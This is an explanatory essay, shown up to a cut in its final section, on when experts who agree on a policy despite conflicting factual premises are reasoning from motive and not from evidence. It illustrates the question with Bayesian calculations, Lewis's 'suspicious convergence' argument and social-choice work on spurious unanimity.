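# When experts who disagree about the facts agree on the policy: convergence as a sign of motivated reasoning

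## What agreement from conflicting premises can and cannot show

Advisers to governments, courts and charities usually support their recommendations with factual claims. Sometimes two advisers recommend the same policy based on claims that cannot both be true. The policy may be a good one whichever adviser has the facts right, or both advisers may have wanted it from the start and found their reasons afterwards. Philosophers of science have long studied when agreement between separate lines of argument counts as evidence, and psychologists have studied how wishes affect reasoning. Interpreting the advisers' agreement requires both kinds of research.

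Suppose a regional government has to decide whether to build a railway line. One transport economist forecasts that the region's population will grow by a third over twenty years, and recommends the line because the roads could not carry the extra traffic. Another forecasts that the population will shrink by a tenth, and recommends the line because more people would stay if transport were better. At most one of these forecasts can be right, and both would be wrong if the population stayed roughly level. A minister who reads only the recommendations will see that the economists agree about the line, but not that their forecasts conflict.

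Each forecast here is a premise, a factual claim that an expert gives as a reason for a recommendation. The recommendation is the policy of building the line. Because the two premises are incompatible, at least one economist is wrong about the facts. Convergence is agreement on a recommendation among people who start from different premises or aims. A stake is whatever an expert gains or loses by a recommendation. Money is the obvious example, as it would be if both economists consulted for the construction company, but an expert may also have a position or reputation to protect, a group to stay in, or an earlier public commitment to keep.

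Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of arriving at a particular answer. People with a particular answer in mind try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot find enough to support it. They fail to notice that they have searched only part of what they know, and that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. A motivated reasoner therefore need not be lying. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list material incentives and threats to a person's identity among the possible motives, and note that researchers have not settled whether incentives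 can produce motivated reasoning when identity is not involved.

### When different routes lead to one result

When people reach the same conclusion by different routes, their agreement is usually evidence that the conclusion is true. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives the example of someone who steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and reads 300 pounds on every one. Any single scale might be faulty, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if all of them were faulty in the same way. The matching readings are easily explained if the person weighs 300 pounds. Philosophers call a result robust when people can reach it in several independent ways.

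The most famous scientific case is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument that atoms exist. Perrin compared thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. They relied on phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the jittering of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and the values all fell between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. In *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, Castellani finds that philosophers broadly agree that this concordance gave the atomic hypothesis something more than ordinary confirmation, but disagree about what it was. Some infer that atoms exist because they best explain the agreement. Others allow only an inference to its most probable cause, or want separate grounds for thinking that there is no undiscovered rival explanation. On Castellani's account, convergence arguments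 commonly need different starting points and independent routes from them to the shared result.

If each of *m* independent derivations has a probability *p* of failing, they all fail with probability *pᵐ* (Wimsatt 1981, *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*). Three derivations that each have a one in five chance of error will all be wrong less than one time in a hundred. This holds only if the errors are independent, and Wimsatt describes a case in which they were not. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of group selection (natural selection between groups of organisms), and almost all of them implied that it should rarely matter in nature. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found group selection strong enough to overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

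When Wade re-examined the models, he found five recurring assumptions that were biologically unrealistic and that each independently biased the result against group selection. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared wish to reject it can hardly explain the pattern. Wimsatt instead blames shared habits of simplification, which can lead experts to agree for a bad reason without any motivated reasoning.

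Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, rejects this whole way of arguing. Its defenders usually require conditional independence, meaning that if the claim is true, learning that one procedure supported it should not change the probability that another will. Hudson objects that trivially repeating one experiment would pass this test, so a scientist could pile up support that way. This objection doesn't seem to rule out every such argument, because the condition must also hold when the claim is false, and two scales from the same bad batch would fail it in that case. But Hudson's diagnosis holds up well. Procedures may share causes that have nothing to do with whether the claim is true, and those causes can produce the agreement.

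### Why contradictory premises are different

Perrin's thirteen determinations could all have been sound, and Harris's scales could all have been working, but the two economists' arguments cannot both be sound, because a sound argument needs true premises and theirs conflict. Wimsatt's formula does not apply to them either, because if one forecast is right, the other is wrong. The probabilities of two incompatible forecasts cannot add up to more than one, so a minister with no reason to prefer either economist can give each forecast at most an even chance, however confident the economists sound.

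An obvious objection is that scientists draw conclusions from contradictory assumptions all the time. Levins (1966) recommended this as a method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Biologists cannot model a whole ecosystem, so they simplify, and any result might be an artefact of the simplification. Levins proposed treating one problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption, and concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." One example was the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. The first model allowed only distinct types of environment, the second allowed a continuous range, and the third followed a single gene with two variants, which the other two ignored. The three models produced largely the same results.

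Levins's false assumptions, however, are not supposed to produce the result. A biologist can replace one with another and get the same result, which suggests that it comes from the assumption the models share. Each economist, by contrast, offers a forecast as *the reason* to build. If the minister sets both forecasts aside, there may be no reason left. If the economists still share one, perhaps that the existing track is worn out, the minister should ask for evidence about the track. Harris doubts that the argument from coincidence works even for models. A person's weight causes the scales to agree, but no similar process connects a true conclusion with the output of models that contain false assumptions. The same doubt applies to advisers, since an economist who gets from a false forecast to a good policy has been lucky, unless the policy also follows from the true forecast.

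That last possibility is how contradictory premises can legitimately support a recommendation. A recommendation is robust if it follows from each of the competing premises, and the probabilities of incompatible premises add because only one can be true. Suppose growth and decline each have a probability of 0.4, and the railway is worth building in both cases. The minister can then be at least 80% confident that it is worth building. (Two independent premises with the same probabilities would cover only 64%, because they overlap.) The remaining 20% is the probability that the population stays level, which neither economist considered. The support comes from two conditional claims, that the railway is worth building if the population grows and that it is worth building if the population shrinks. The minister can have both claims checked without believing either forecast.

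People who disagree about the facts can also agree on a policy without motivated reasoning, because each holds another belief that offsets the difference. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, imagine two people with different beliefs about which institutions are responsible for vaccine development. If each trusts the institution they have in mind, they can give the same answer on whether vaccination should be compulsory. Their agreement is sincere, but a survey with only that question would not reveal their different beliefs about who develops vaccines. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin calls agreement on a choice but not on the reasons for it spurious unanimity.

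### How much to suspect a motive

The less innocent explanation is that a shared stake produced both recommendations, in which case the contradictory premises would not be surprising. On Kunda's account, each economist looks for whatever would make a respectable case for the railway, and the two need not settle on the same premises. Honest economists with opposite forecasts should disagree about the railway more often, which is why Gregory Lewis, writing about charity, calls such unlikely convergence suspicious.

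How suspicious is a matter of arithmetic. Take the hypothesis that a wish for the railway fixed both recommendations before either economist looked at the evidence, and suppose the minister gives it a probability of 0.2 at the outset. If the hypothesis is true, both economists will recommend the line with probability 0.95. If it is false, two economists with forecasts this far apart will both arrive at the line with probability 0.3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability after an observation, gives the probability of a motive once the minister has seen them agree:

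(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.19 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.44

The minister's suspicion has more than doubled, although a motive is still a little less likely than not. Now suppose the minister has someone work through both cases and learns that the line would pay for itself whether the population grows or shrinks. Honest economists would then agree much more often. If the probability that they agree is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the probability of a motive is 0.19 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.21, almost the same as the minister's starting estimate.

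None of these inputs was measured. The 0.2 reflects what the minister knew before comparing the recommendations: who pays the economists, what they have said in public before, and how often advisers in their position turn out to have reasoned backwards from a conclusion they wanted. It must leave out the agreement itself, or the minister will count it twice. The 0.95 is below 1 because someone who wants a railway occasionally cannot put together a decent case for it.

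The 0.3 probability of honest agreement is the hardest input to estimate and affects the result most. It depends on how much the recommendation relies on the forecast and on how many options were open, since two people are far more likely to agree on a yes-or-no question than on one of ten routes. The minister's estimate changes according to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the agreement is with a motive than without one. That ratio is about 3.2 when honest agreement has a probability of 0.3, and barely above 1 when it has a probability of 0.9. With the 0.95 fixed, other inputs give the following probabilities of a motive.

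| Probability of a motive at the outset | Honest agreement 0.1 | Honest agreement 0.3 | Honest agreement 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

If the recommendation holds whichever economist is right about the facts, their agreement hardly changes how much suspicion the stakes justify. If it doesn't, the agreement gives even a minister who began with great faith in the economists some reason to look more closely.

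Hutmacher and colleagues describe a problem of "observational equivalence" in research on motivated reasoning. People often already believe what they want to be true, so either the wish or the belief could produce the same biased judgement. Two economists who have seen railways revive one region after another might recommend this line on almost any forecast, without caring whether anybody builds it. The minister should raise the 0.3 for honest economists to allow for such people. Selection has a similar effect. If a campaign group picked the two economists because they favour railways, as one side in a lawsuit picks its witnesses, they were going to agree however honestly each had reasoned, and their agreement is evidence of neither a motive nor a good railway.

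### What exactly loses trust

An answer of 0.44 leaves open whether the minister should put less trust in the economists' reasoning, in their agreement as an extra piece of evidence, or in the proposition that the government should build the railway. The calculation was only about the economists' reasoning, though a single observation can bear on all three. An essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS) makes a similar point about sponsored studies, where a reader has to use the same result to revise beliefs about both the hypothesis and the reliability of the source.

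To see how the three differ, suppose the railway is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone hears from the economists. Honest economists would both recommend it with probability 0.4 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, which averages to the 0.3 used above. Motivated economists would both recommend it with probability 0.95 in either case.

If the minister could rule out a motive, the agreement would be twice as likely if the railway is right as if it is wrong, and would raise the probability that the railway is right from 0.5 to 0.67. With the original 0.2 chance of a motive, the agreement has a probability of 0.51 if the railway is right and 0.35 if it is wrong, so the probability that the railway is right rises only to 0.59. If the minister were certain of a motive, the agreement would be equally likely either way, and the probability that the railway is right would stay at 0.5.

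So as suspicion of the economists rises from zero to certainty, confidence in the railway falls from 0.67 to 0.5 and no further. Discrediting their reasoning removes the support it gave, which leaves the minister as confident as before they spoke. A minister who concluded that the railway must be a bad idea because its advocates had wanted it all along would commit the genetic fallacy, which is to treat the origin of a belief as evidence that the belief is false. Wimsatt similarly notes that when a contradiction in a scientific theory destroys one support for a result, the result survives if it has others. The railway may also have other support, such as freight figures that neither economist looked at.

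Counting motivated agreement as evidence against a project can look like the genetic fallacy even when it is justified. Suppose the construction company hires outside economists only when the government's own appraisal is unfavorable. Motivated agreement would then be more common for bad railways than for good ones, so hearing it should lower the minister's confidence in the railway below 0.5. But to draw that conclusion, the minister would need some record of when the company hires economists, not just knowledge that there is a stake in the outcome.

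Going back to the starting point can still decide the matter. A government that would not spend a billion pounds on an even chance no longer has a case for the line, even though nobody has shown that the line is a bad idea.

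## A charity said to be best for every purpose

The minister's calculation depended mostly on how often honest advisers would agree, and that number was a guess. Gregory Lewis's 2016 essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* offers a way to think about it. Lewis is a doctor involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In the essay's opening conversation, Oliver has concluded that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare, and Oliver replies that the opera is best for human welfare too.

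Oliver could be right, but the best thing for one purpose is usually not the best for another. A love of opera would explain why he makes both claims, with no coincidence needed. Eleanor should be more suspicious the larger the coincidence would have to be for both claims to be true.

### The size of the coincidence

Lewis imagines plotting every donation on a graph, with its value for the arts on one axis and its value for human welfare on the other. If the two aims are unrelated, the points form a shapeless cloud. If they are perfectly correlated, the points form a line, and the best donation for the arts must also be the best for welfare. Most pairs of aims fall somewhere between, so a donation that is good for one tends to be good for the other, but Lewis argues that the best donation for one is usually not the best for the other.

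One reason is trade-offs. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. The other reason is chance. Many donations are nearly as good for the arts as the best one, and welfare also depends on things unrelated to the arts. One of these donations will probably do well enough on those things to benefit welfare more than the opera does. Lewis described the geometry in an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2015). On a scatter plot, correlated points fill an ellipse, and because the end of an ellipse is rounded, the point furthest to the right is rarely also the highest. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*: in one set of measurements, grip strength and arm strength were strongly correlated, but the person with the strongest arm did not have the strongest grip.

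In the simplest case, the two aims are unrelated, so the option that is best for the arts is no more likely than any other to be best for welfare. With N options, the probability that the same one is best for both is 1/N.

With two options and correlated aims, the same option wins twice if it is ahead on both scores or behind on both. If the scores are normally distributed (they follow a bell curve) and have a correlation of r, the probability of this is

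1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is 0.5 when r is 0 and 0.67 when r is 0.5. For larger numbers of options there is no such simple formula, but the essayist Gwern ran simulations for *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The table combines some of those results with the 1/N rule.

| Number of options | Chance of a shared winner, unrelated aims | Chance of a shared winner, r = 0.25 | Correlation needed for an even chance |
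|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.85 |

With a hundred options, the correlation between how well they serve two aims has to be about 0.91 for there to be an even chance that the same one is best for both. Few pairs of charitable aims can be that closely related.

Lewis lists three conditions that make a shared winner less surprising, and the table covers two of them: few options and a strong correlation. For example, if the only alternative to funding the opera were punching people in the face, the opera would be best for nearly every purpose. The third condition is heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, as they would be if a few charities did many times more good than the rest. Lewis thinks heavy tails stretch the ellipse until it comes to a point.

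Heavy tails help Oliver only if they come from something that both aims share. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, studied how often a single event, such as one large storm, produces the record at several weather stations. They show that the probability depends only on how the measurements at the stations are linked, not on how heavy the tail is at any one station. Stretching the scale at one station changes how far the record is ahead of the other measurements, but not which event set it. If a few charities are far better run than the others, and good management matters a great deal for both the arts and welfare, one charity may well top both lists. If the extreme values come from something that matters for only one aim, the coincidence remains unlikely.

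When the extremes are linked, adding options reduces the chance of a shared winner much less. In the family of models that Dombry and colleagues analyse, the chance for two lists is p + (1 − p)/N, where N is the number of options and p is a limit set by the strength of the link. If p is 0.5, the chance is 0.55 with ten options and still just over 0.5 with a hundred. With normally distributed scores, the chance would keep falling towards 1/N.

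### Yes-or-no questions and detailed plans

If two economists are each equally likely to support or oppose building a railway, and their answers are unrelated, they will agree half the time. If they instead choose among ten routes, three sets of stations and two ways of paying, there are sixty possible packages, and unrelated choices would match one time in sixty. Agreement on a detailed plan therefore needs explaining much more than agreement on a yes-or-no policy does.

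The two economists may agree without sharing a motive, because one package is plainly better than the rest or because both copied it from the same report. A motive would explain their agreement on the details only if it were as specific as the plan, as it would be if both owned land beside the same proposed station. A general fondness for railways wouldn't be enough, because two enthusiasts can want different routes.

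Options are hard to count because people can group them in different ways. Lewis gives the example of the claim that veganism is the best diet for animals, the environment, health and taste. A reader objected that "vegan" covers many diets, and that the best diet by each standard might be one of them. Lewis agreed that this made the claim less surprising, but replied that most possible diets include some animal products, so it would still be odd if the best diet by every standard were vegan. If a quarter of all diets were vegan and the four standards were unrelated, the chance of this would be one in 256. A more modest claim, that veganism is best for animals, generally better for health and the environment, and worse for taste, doesn't require such a coincidence.

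### When one policy really does serve two aims

Some policies have more than one benefit. Burning less coal slows climate change and cleans the air, so someone who recommends it on both grounds doesn't seem to be rationalising. A commenter in an online discussion of Lewis's argument accepts that both benefits are real, but denies that the same policy is best for both. Replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution by a factor of about fifteen, but carbon emissions by a factor of only about two. Taking sulphur out of diesel greatly improves air quality but does little for the climate. Similarly, someone who promotes meat substitutes to spare animals would probably start with chicken, while someone worried about the climate would start with beef.

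Co-benefits are a good reason to expect a policy to do well by both standards, but only a weak reason to expect it to be the best by both. If both aims matter, it may be sensible to choose the policy with the highest total benefit, even if it is the best for neither. An adviser who openly chooses this way doesn't need to explain why one policy would be the best for both aims.

The commenter's opponent argued more convincingly that when nobody can measure what helps with some aim, an option known to be excellent for related aims is a reasonable guess. Lewis accepts that if Eleanor knew only that the opera was best for the arts, it would be her best single guess for welfare, although she should expect to be wrong. With twenty options and a correlation of 0.25, the opera would be best for welfare 11% of the time, and each of the others a little under 5% on average. But Eleanor can usually do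 better by looking directly for what improves welfare.

*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* (2021) applies the objection to a dispute within effective altruism. Longtermists hold that making the far future go well matters enormously because so many people may live in it. The essay collects ten admittedly weak arguments that the best way to help the far future could also be the best way to help people soon. For instance, planners rarely work out details more than 10 to 25 years ahead, so both camps might want to leave the world in good shape 25 years from now. And a few methods, such as becoming prime minister or reforming science, might be powerful enough to beat everything else for both purposes. This last argument is another case of the shared heavy tail, and it is a good one if such methods exist.

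The essay's author conceded that the case felt "a bit contrived" and that someone could build a similar one for the opposite conclusion. A critic replied that a society may need different strengths for the far future than it needs sooner, and that someone who wants to improve one thing should normally aim at that thing. The author's most convincing suggestion is that the answer varies from person to person. A programmer might choose AI safety research on one view and a well-paid job that funds donations on the other. A policymaker might do best on either view by improving the institutions within reach, though perhaps only because policymakers have fewer good options.

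### Beliefs that change and advice that does not

Lewis also describes a sign of bias that people can look for in themselves: they change their mind about an important question, but not about closely related ones. A person who becomes convinced that the far future matters more than anything else would normally rethink where to donate and what work to do. Lewis noticed that many people instead kept the same charity or career and found new reasons for it.

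Supporters of anti-poverty and animal charities, for example, would grant that the far future was overwhelmingly important, then argue that their charity was still best because its benefits were solid and would spread over time, while direct work on the far future was speculative. Lewis points out that only the charity's immediate benefits are solid. Its effects on the far future are speculative too, and Lewis had seen nobody show that they were *less* speculative than those of direct work, or that the charity influenced the future more than other indirect methods would. People seemed to stop arguing once they had enough to keep their old conclusion.

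The same coincidence recurred in the choice of animal projects. If animal charities mattered mainly for their effect on the far future, their supporters should have looked for the animal projects that affected it most. But they usually recommended the same projects as before.

A recommendation can survive a change of belief for good reasons. The belief may never have been a crux, meaning a premise on which the recommendation depends. Someone who has spent ten years training as a surgeon may do more good by staying in surgery than by starting again. People can also look more committed than they are. The head of an anti-poverty organisation replied to Lewis that people often asked her to defend poverty as the most important cause, although she was deeply unsure that it was. Lewis admitted making the same suspicious arguments for anti-poverty work, and doubted that the merits had much to do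 with Lewis's own decision to stay in medicine.

### Bias or inside knowledge

Oliver could also argue that people who know the opera well may see benefits that outsiders miss, which would explain why opera lovers so often think it good for human welfare. Lewis suggests three ways to check this.

If people are responding to the evidence, the order in which they came across the considerations should not matter much. If people who discovered the opera before they thought about human welfare make Oliver's claim far more often than people who did the reverse, at least one group is biased, though the comparison alone doesn't show which. The comparison is also valid only if the groups are otherwise alike, and people who seek out opera early in life may differ from the rest in many ways.

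Eleanor can also look at how people change their minds. If the better reasoners tend to switch their support from the opera to a charity that prevents malaria, that counts against the opera and against the claim that its supporters have special insight. A 2019 survey of Lewis's own movement by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 42% of effective altruists had changed the cause they focused on since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and the prevention of catastrophes.

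These figures may only reflect where people started, not the strength of the case for the long-term future. Suppose 600 people begin with global poverty and 100 with the far future, and a fifth of each group switches. Then 120 people leave poverty and 20 leave the far future, although the two groups lose the same share of their members. Lewis similarly warns that, because poverty is much the better-known cause, people who are open to arguments about the far future have usually met the arguments about poverty first, while few people go from the far future to poverty.

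Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that engagement with the movement is by far the strongest predictor of people's priorities. The most engaged members rate AI risk and animal welfare more highly, while the least engaged give more weight to climate change, global health and poverty. The survey can't show whether people learned something through their involvement or whether those who already agreed with the movement's leaders became more involved.

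Performance on related questions is probably the best of Lewis's checks, because it doesn't depend on who joined which group, or when. If opera insiders know more than outsiders, they should do better on related questions whose answers can be checked, such as how expert opinion will shift. Insiders who do no better may still be right about the opera, but Eleanor has little reason to take their word for it.

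### From one donor to two experts

Lewis wrote about one person with several aims, and the minister has two experts with conflicting premises, but the same arithmetic applies. Each forecast ranks the transport options, just as each aim ranked the donations, and r now measures whether the options that would do well if the population grows would also do well if it shrinks. It could easily be negative, since a project designed to relieve crowded roads may be useless if the roads are empty. At r = −0.5, with two options to choose from, the forecasts favour the same one only a third of the time, so honest agreement can be rarer between opposed forecasts than between unrelated ones.

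The comparison is weaker on motives. Oliver makes both claims and so has to defend the coincidence, whereas each economist makes only one and may never have heard of the other's forecast. A single attachment explains everything Oliver says, but the economists would need a shared stake or two separate ones that happen to favour the same railway. If each economist has a one in five chance of wanting the line for private reasons, and those reasons are unconnected, the chance that both do is one in twenty-five. It could be close to one in five if the same construction company pays them both.

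Lewis's sign, an unchanged recommendation, is also easier to find in one economist's publications than in a pair of experts, who may differ in much besides their forecasts. An economist who forecast growth five years ago, forecasts decline today and has recommended the same line throughout is in much the same position as Oliver. The minister can check whether the earlier report mentioned any benefit to a shrinking region, or whether that argument appeared only after the forecast changed.

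## A duel and a dam: agreement produced by honest disagreement

The minister has so far looked for signs that the economists wanted the railway before they had reasons for it. But two people can also reason honestly, contradict each other on the facts, and agree on a policy without their agreement supporting it. This can happen when they also want different things, and their disagreement about goals offsets their disagreement about the facts.

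Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If the first man thinks he will win with probability p, the duel is worth this much to him:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

This is above zero only if p is more than 5/6, or about 83%. The second man has the same payoffs, so he must also be more than 83% sure of winning. Their estimates add up to more than 166%, but their actual chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%. At least one of them is badly wrong, but neither has to be vain or dishonest, since each may have practised in secret and once seen the other miss.

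If the men held the same belief about who would win, at least one would back down. When the first man's chance of winning is p, the duel is worth 6p − 5 to him and 1 − 6p to the second man. These values add up to −4 whatever p is, so they cannot both be positive. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society cannot use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that somebody should stop it.

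### A dam that suits two forecasts

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, give an example closer to policy advice. A country has a large fishery and an influential environmental technology sector. If the sea warms by 3 degrees or more, predators will move in and wipe out the fish. The technology sector has developed an expensive defence, which we can picture as a dam across a bay. The dam would keep the fishery going if the sea warmed by more than 3 degrees, but significantly reduce the catch if it warmed by less.

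The fishery expects at least 4 degrees of warming and wants the dam. The technology sector expects only 2 degrees but also wants the dam, because the country would be investing in its product. If the fishery accepted the technology sector's forecast, it would oppose the dam, because it would lose fish and gain nothing. The technology sector would presumably still want the sale even if it accepted the fishery's forecast.

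The technology sector has a stake in the dam, but its forecast shows no sign of motivated reasoning. If the sector were fitting its facts to its wishes, it would predict 4 degrees, the forecast under which the dam would be useful. Its support doesn't depend on the temperature, so it provides no evidence about whether the dam will protect any fish. The government has only one argument for the dam, and it depends on the accuracy of the fishery's forecast.

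### The Pareto principle

Economists generally accept the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if every member does. The principle appears to favour both the duel and the dam. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, objects that a preference is not in itself a reason. An official deciding on society's behalf needs reasons, and under the principle can take them only from the members. If the members' reasons conflict, the principle provides no way to choose between them, so the official is free to decide either way.

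Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and visitors that it will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't use their agreement to justify funding it.

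If two people want opposite outcomes and disagree about which of two events is more likely, both will favour a plan that gives each of them the outcome they want in the event they expect. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone votes to require a two-thirds majority.

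The Pareto principle also causes a more formal problem. Suppose each member of a group weighs outcomes by their probability, and the group must decide the same way, using one set of probabilities and one set of values. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that if the members differ in both their probabilities and their values, the group generally cannot respect every unanimous preference unless it adopts one member's probabilities or values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reports that the difficulty remains even if the group can treat its members' beliefs more flexibly.

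The duel suggests why. A mediator who cares equally about both men will value the duel at −4 in total, whatever the mediator believes about their marksmanship. To prefer the duel, the mediator would have to side with one man on both counts, giving him more than five-sixths of the weight and being more than five-sixths sure that he will win.

### Counting agreement only where beliefs are shared

Gilboa and colleagues respond by narrowing the principle so that society has to respect a unanimous preference only if everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter to the choice. The impossibility then disappears. Society's values become a weighted sum of its members' values, and its probabilities become a weighted average of theirs. The narrower principle doesn't require society to approve the duel or the dam, because the parties disagree about who will win and how far the sea will warm.

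The narrower principle is still too generous in one respect, because people sometimes agree on a probability only because each lacks some information. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn was odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball is 90% sure that the other person drew a black one, and so answers "odd". If both say "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls, which makes the number even.

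Both people reasoned correctly and agreed, and both were wrong. Averaging their probabilities would repeat the mistake. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call this "complementary ignorance" and point out that society would do better to pool what people know. A minister can guard against it by having the experts exchange their evidence before treating a fact they agree on as settled. In Mongin's example, each person would change their answer after hearing the other's evidence.

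### The no-betting condition

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a less demanding fix. Everyone affected must prefer the option, and there must be at least one belief that, if they all held it, would make them all prefer the option. Nobody has to actually hold that belief.

The condition excludes pure bets. Suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, Bill thinks the chance is one-third, and each stakes a dollar. Both expect to gain, but no single probability could give both an expected gain, because one wins exactly what the other loses.

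Agnes and Barry also disagree, but their deal passes the test. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails, and she won't risk her own money. Barry puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Agnes thinks the chance of success is 90%, and Barry thinks it is 30%. Barry would expect to make money at any chance above one in six, and Agnes risks nothing. They would make the same deal if they both believed 30% or both believed 90%.

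The dam passes too, since both sectors would want it if they both expected 4 degrees. So passing means only that everyone would be right to agree under some possible set of facts. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2021) uses a stricter condition, which counts agreement only if it holds under all the beliefs that society could consider reasonable. One way to apply this is to ask whether each person would still support the policy if they held the others' beliefs. The fishery would not, so the dam fails this version. A policy that passes it is a robust recommendation in the opening section's sense, at least across the experts' own premises.

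| Choice | Would everyone favour it on some shared belief? | Would everyone favour it on the others' beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Duel | No | No |
| Oil-price bet | No | No |
| Start-up | Yes | Yes |
| Dam | Yes, if they expected 4 degrees | No, the fishery would oppose it at 2 degrees |

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that almost anything can pass the no-betting condition if a far-fetched possibility is added. Suppose the duel might leave both men unhurt and famous, which each values at 10. If they both gave this a one in five chance and otherwise thought themselves evenly matched, both would want to fight. *Belief-consistent Pareto dominance* closes this loophole by requiring the shared belief to match whatever the parties already agree on. If both men think this outcome is impossible, nobody can use it to defend the duel.

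### A test for expert panels

The minister can't apply the no-betting condition to the two economists using only their recommendations. Suppose for simplicity that the region will either grow or shrink. The minister can ask each economist at what probability of growth they would change their recommendation.

Suppose the first economist wants to relieve the roads and would recommend the railway only if the chance of population growth were above 70%. The second wants to stop people leaving and would recommend it only if that chance were below 40%. No probability satisfies both, so their agreement is like the duellists'. Whatever chance of growth the minister settles on, at least one of the economists would advise against the railway if they accepted that figure.

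If one economist would instead recommend the railway when the chance of growth is above 30%, and the other when it is below 60%, both would recommend it at any probability in between. The minister could then look for evidence on whether the chance of growth is in that range. The minister would miss this overlap by asking each economist only about cases where growth or decline is certain, because each would reject the railway in one of them.

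The answers can also reveal an unstated disagreement. Two experts who want exactly the same things and agree about what the policy would do in each case will always pass, because each would reach the other's recommendation from the other's forecast. So if the economists fail, they must differ about something besides the population, perhaps what the railway is for or how many people it would persuade to stay.

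Passing the test doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. Two economists determined to have the railway might recommend it at any probability of growth, and they would pass more easily than honest colleagues.

### Experts who give ranges

Experts are often unwilling to name a single probability. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) imagine that the French government puts the chance of 4 degrees of warming under some European climate policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. If each government counts a policy as better only when it is better at every probability in that government's range, the European Commission can respect their agreements by using only the probabilities both find plausible, from 40% to 50%.

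But even people with identical ranges can agree spuriously. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) consider two politicians comparing a reform with the status quo. Both think the chance that world events will take a certain turn is between 20% and 80%. If events take that turn, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second. Otherwise, these values are reversed. The status quo is worth 0 to both.

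The reform is worth 10 to the first politician at a probability of 80%, and 10 to the second at 20%. Neither can therefore say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform across the whole range. Both decline to endorse the status quo, but they rely on opposite ends of that range. At every probability, the reform would leave the two of them worse off by a combined 40.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that if people's interests are varied enough, a group that always respects this kind of shared refusal has to ignore some members' interests entirely, unless all the members hold the same single probability and not just the same range of probabilities. The group can avoid this problem by respecting such refusals only when its members value the possible outcomes in the same way.

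When a panel says "none of us can endorse the current policy", it sounds like a cautious finding, especially if every member has signed a published range. The minister should ask which part of the range each member is relying on. Here the first politician prefers the reform only if the probability is above 70%, and the second only if it is below 30%, so they would fail the no-betting test.

### When reasons do not matter

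One can reply that if everyone affected wants something, their reasons are nobody else's business. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) defends a "consenting-adults criterion" for investors who know that they are trading only because their beliefs differ. If the trade harms nobody else, Duffie sees no convincing reason to stop it, and asks why regulators should respect differences in taste but not differences in belief. An observer often cannot tell from choices alone whether taste or belief is behind a trade.

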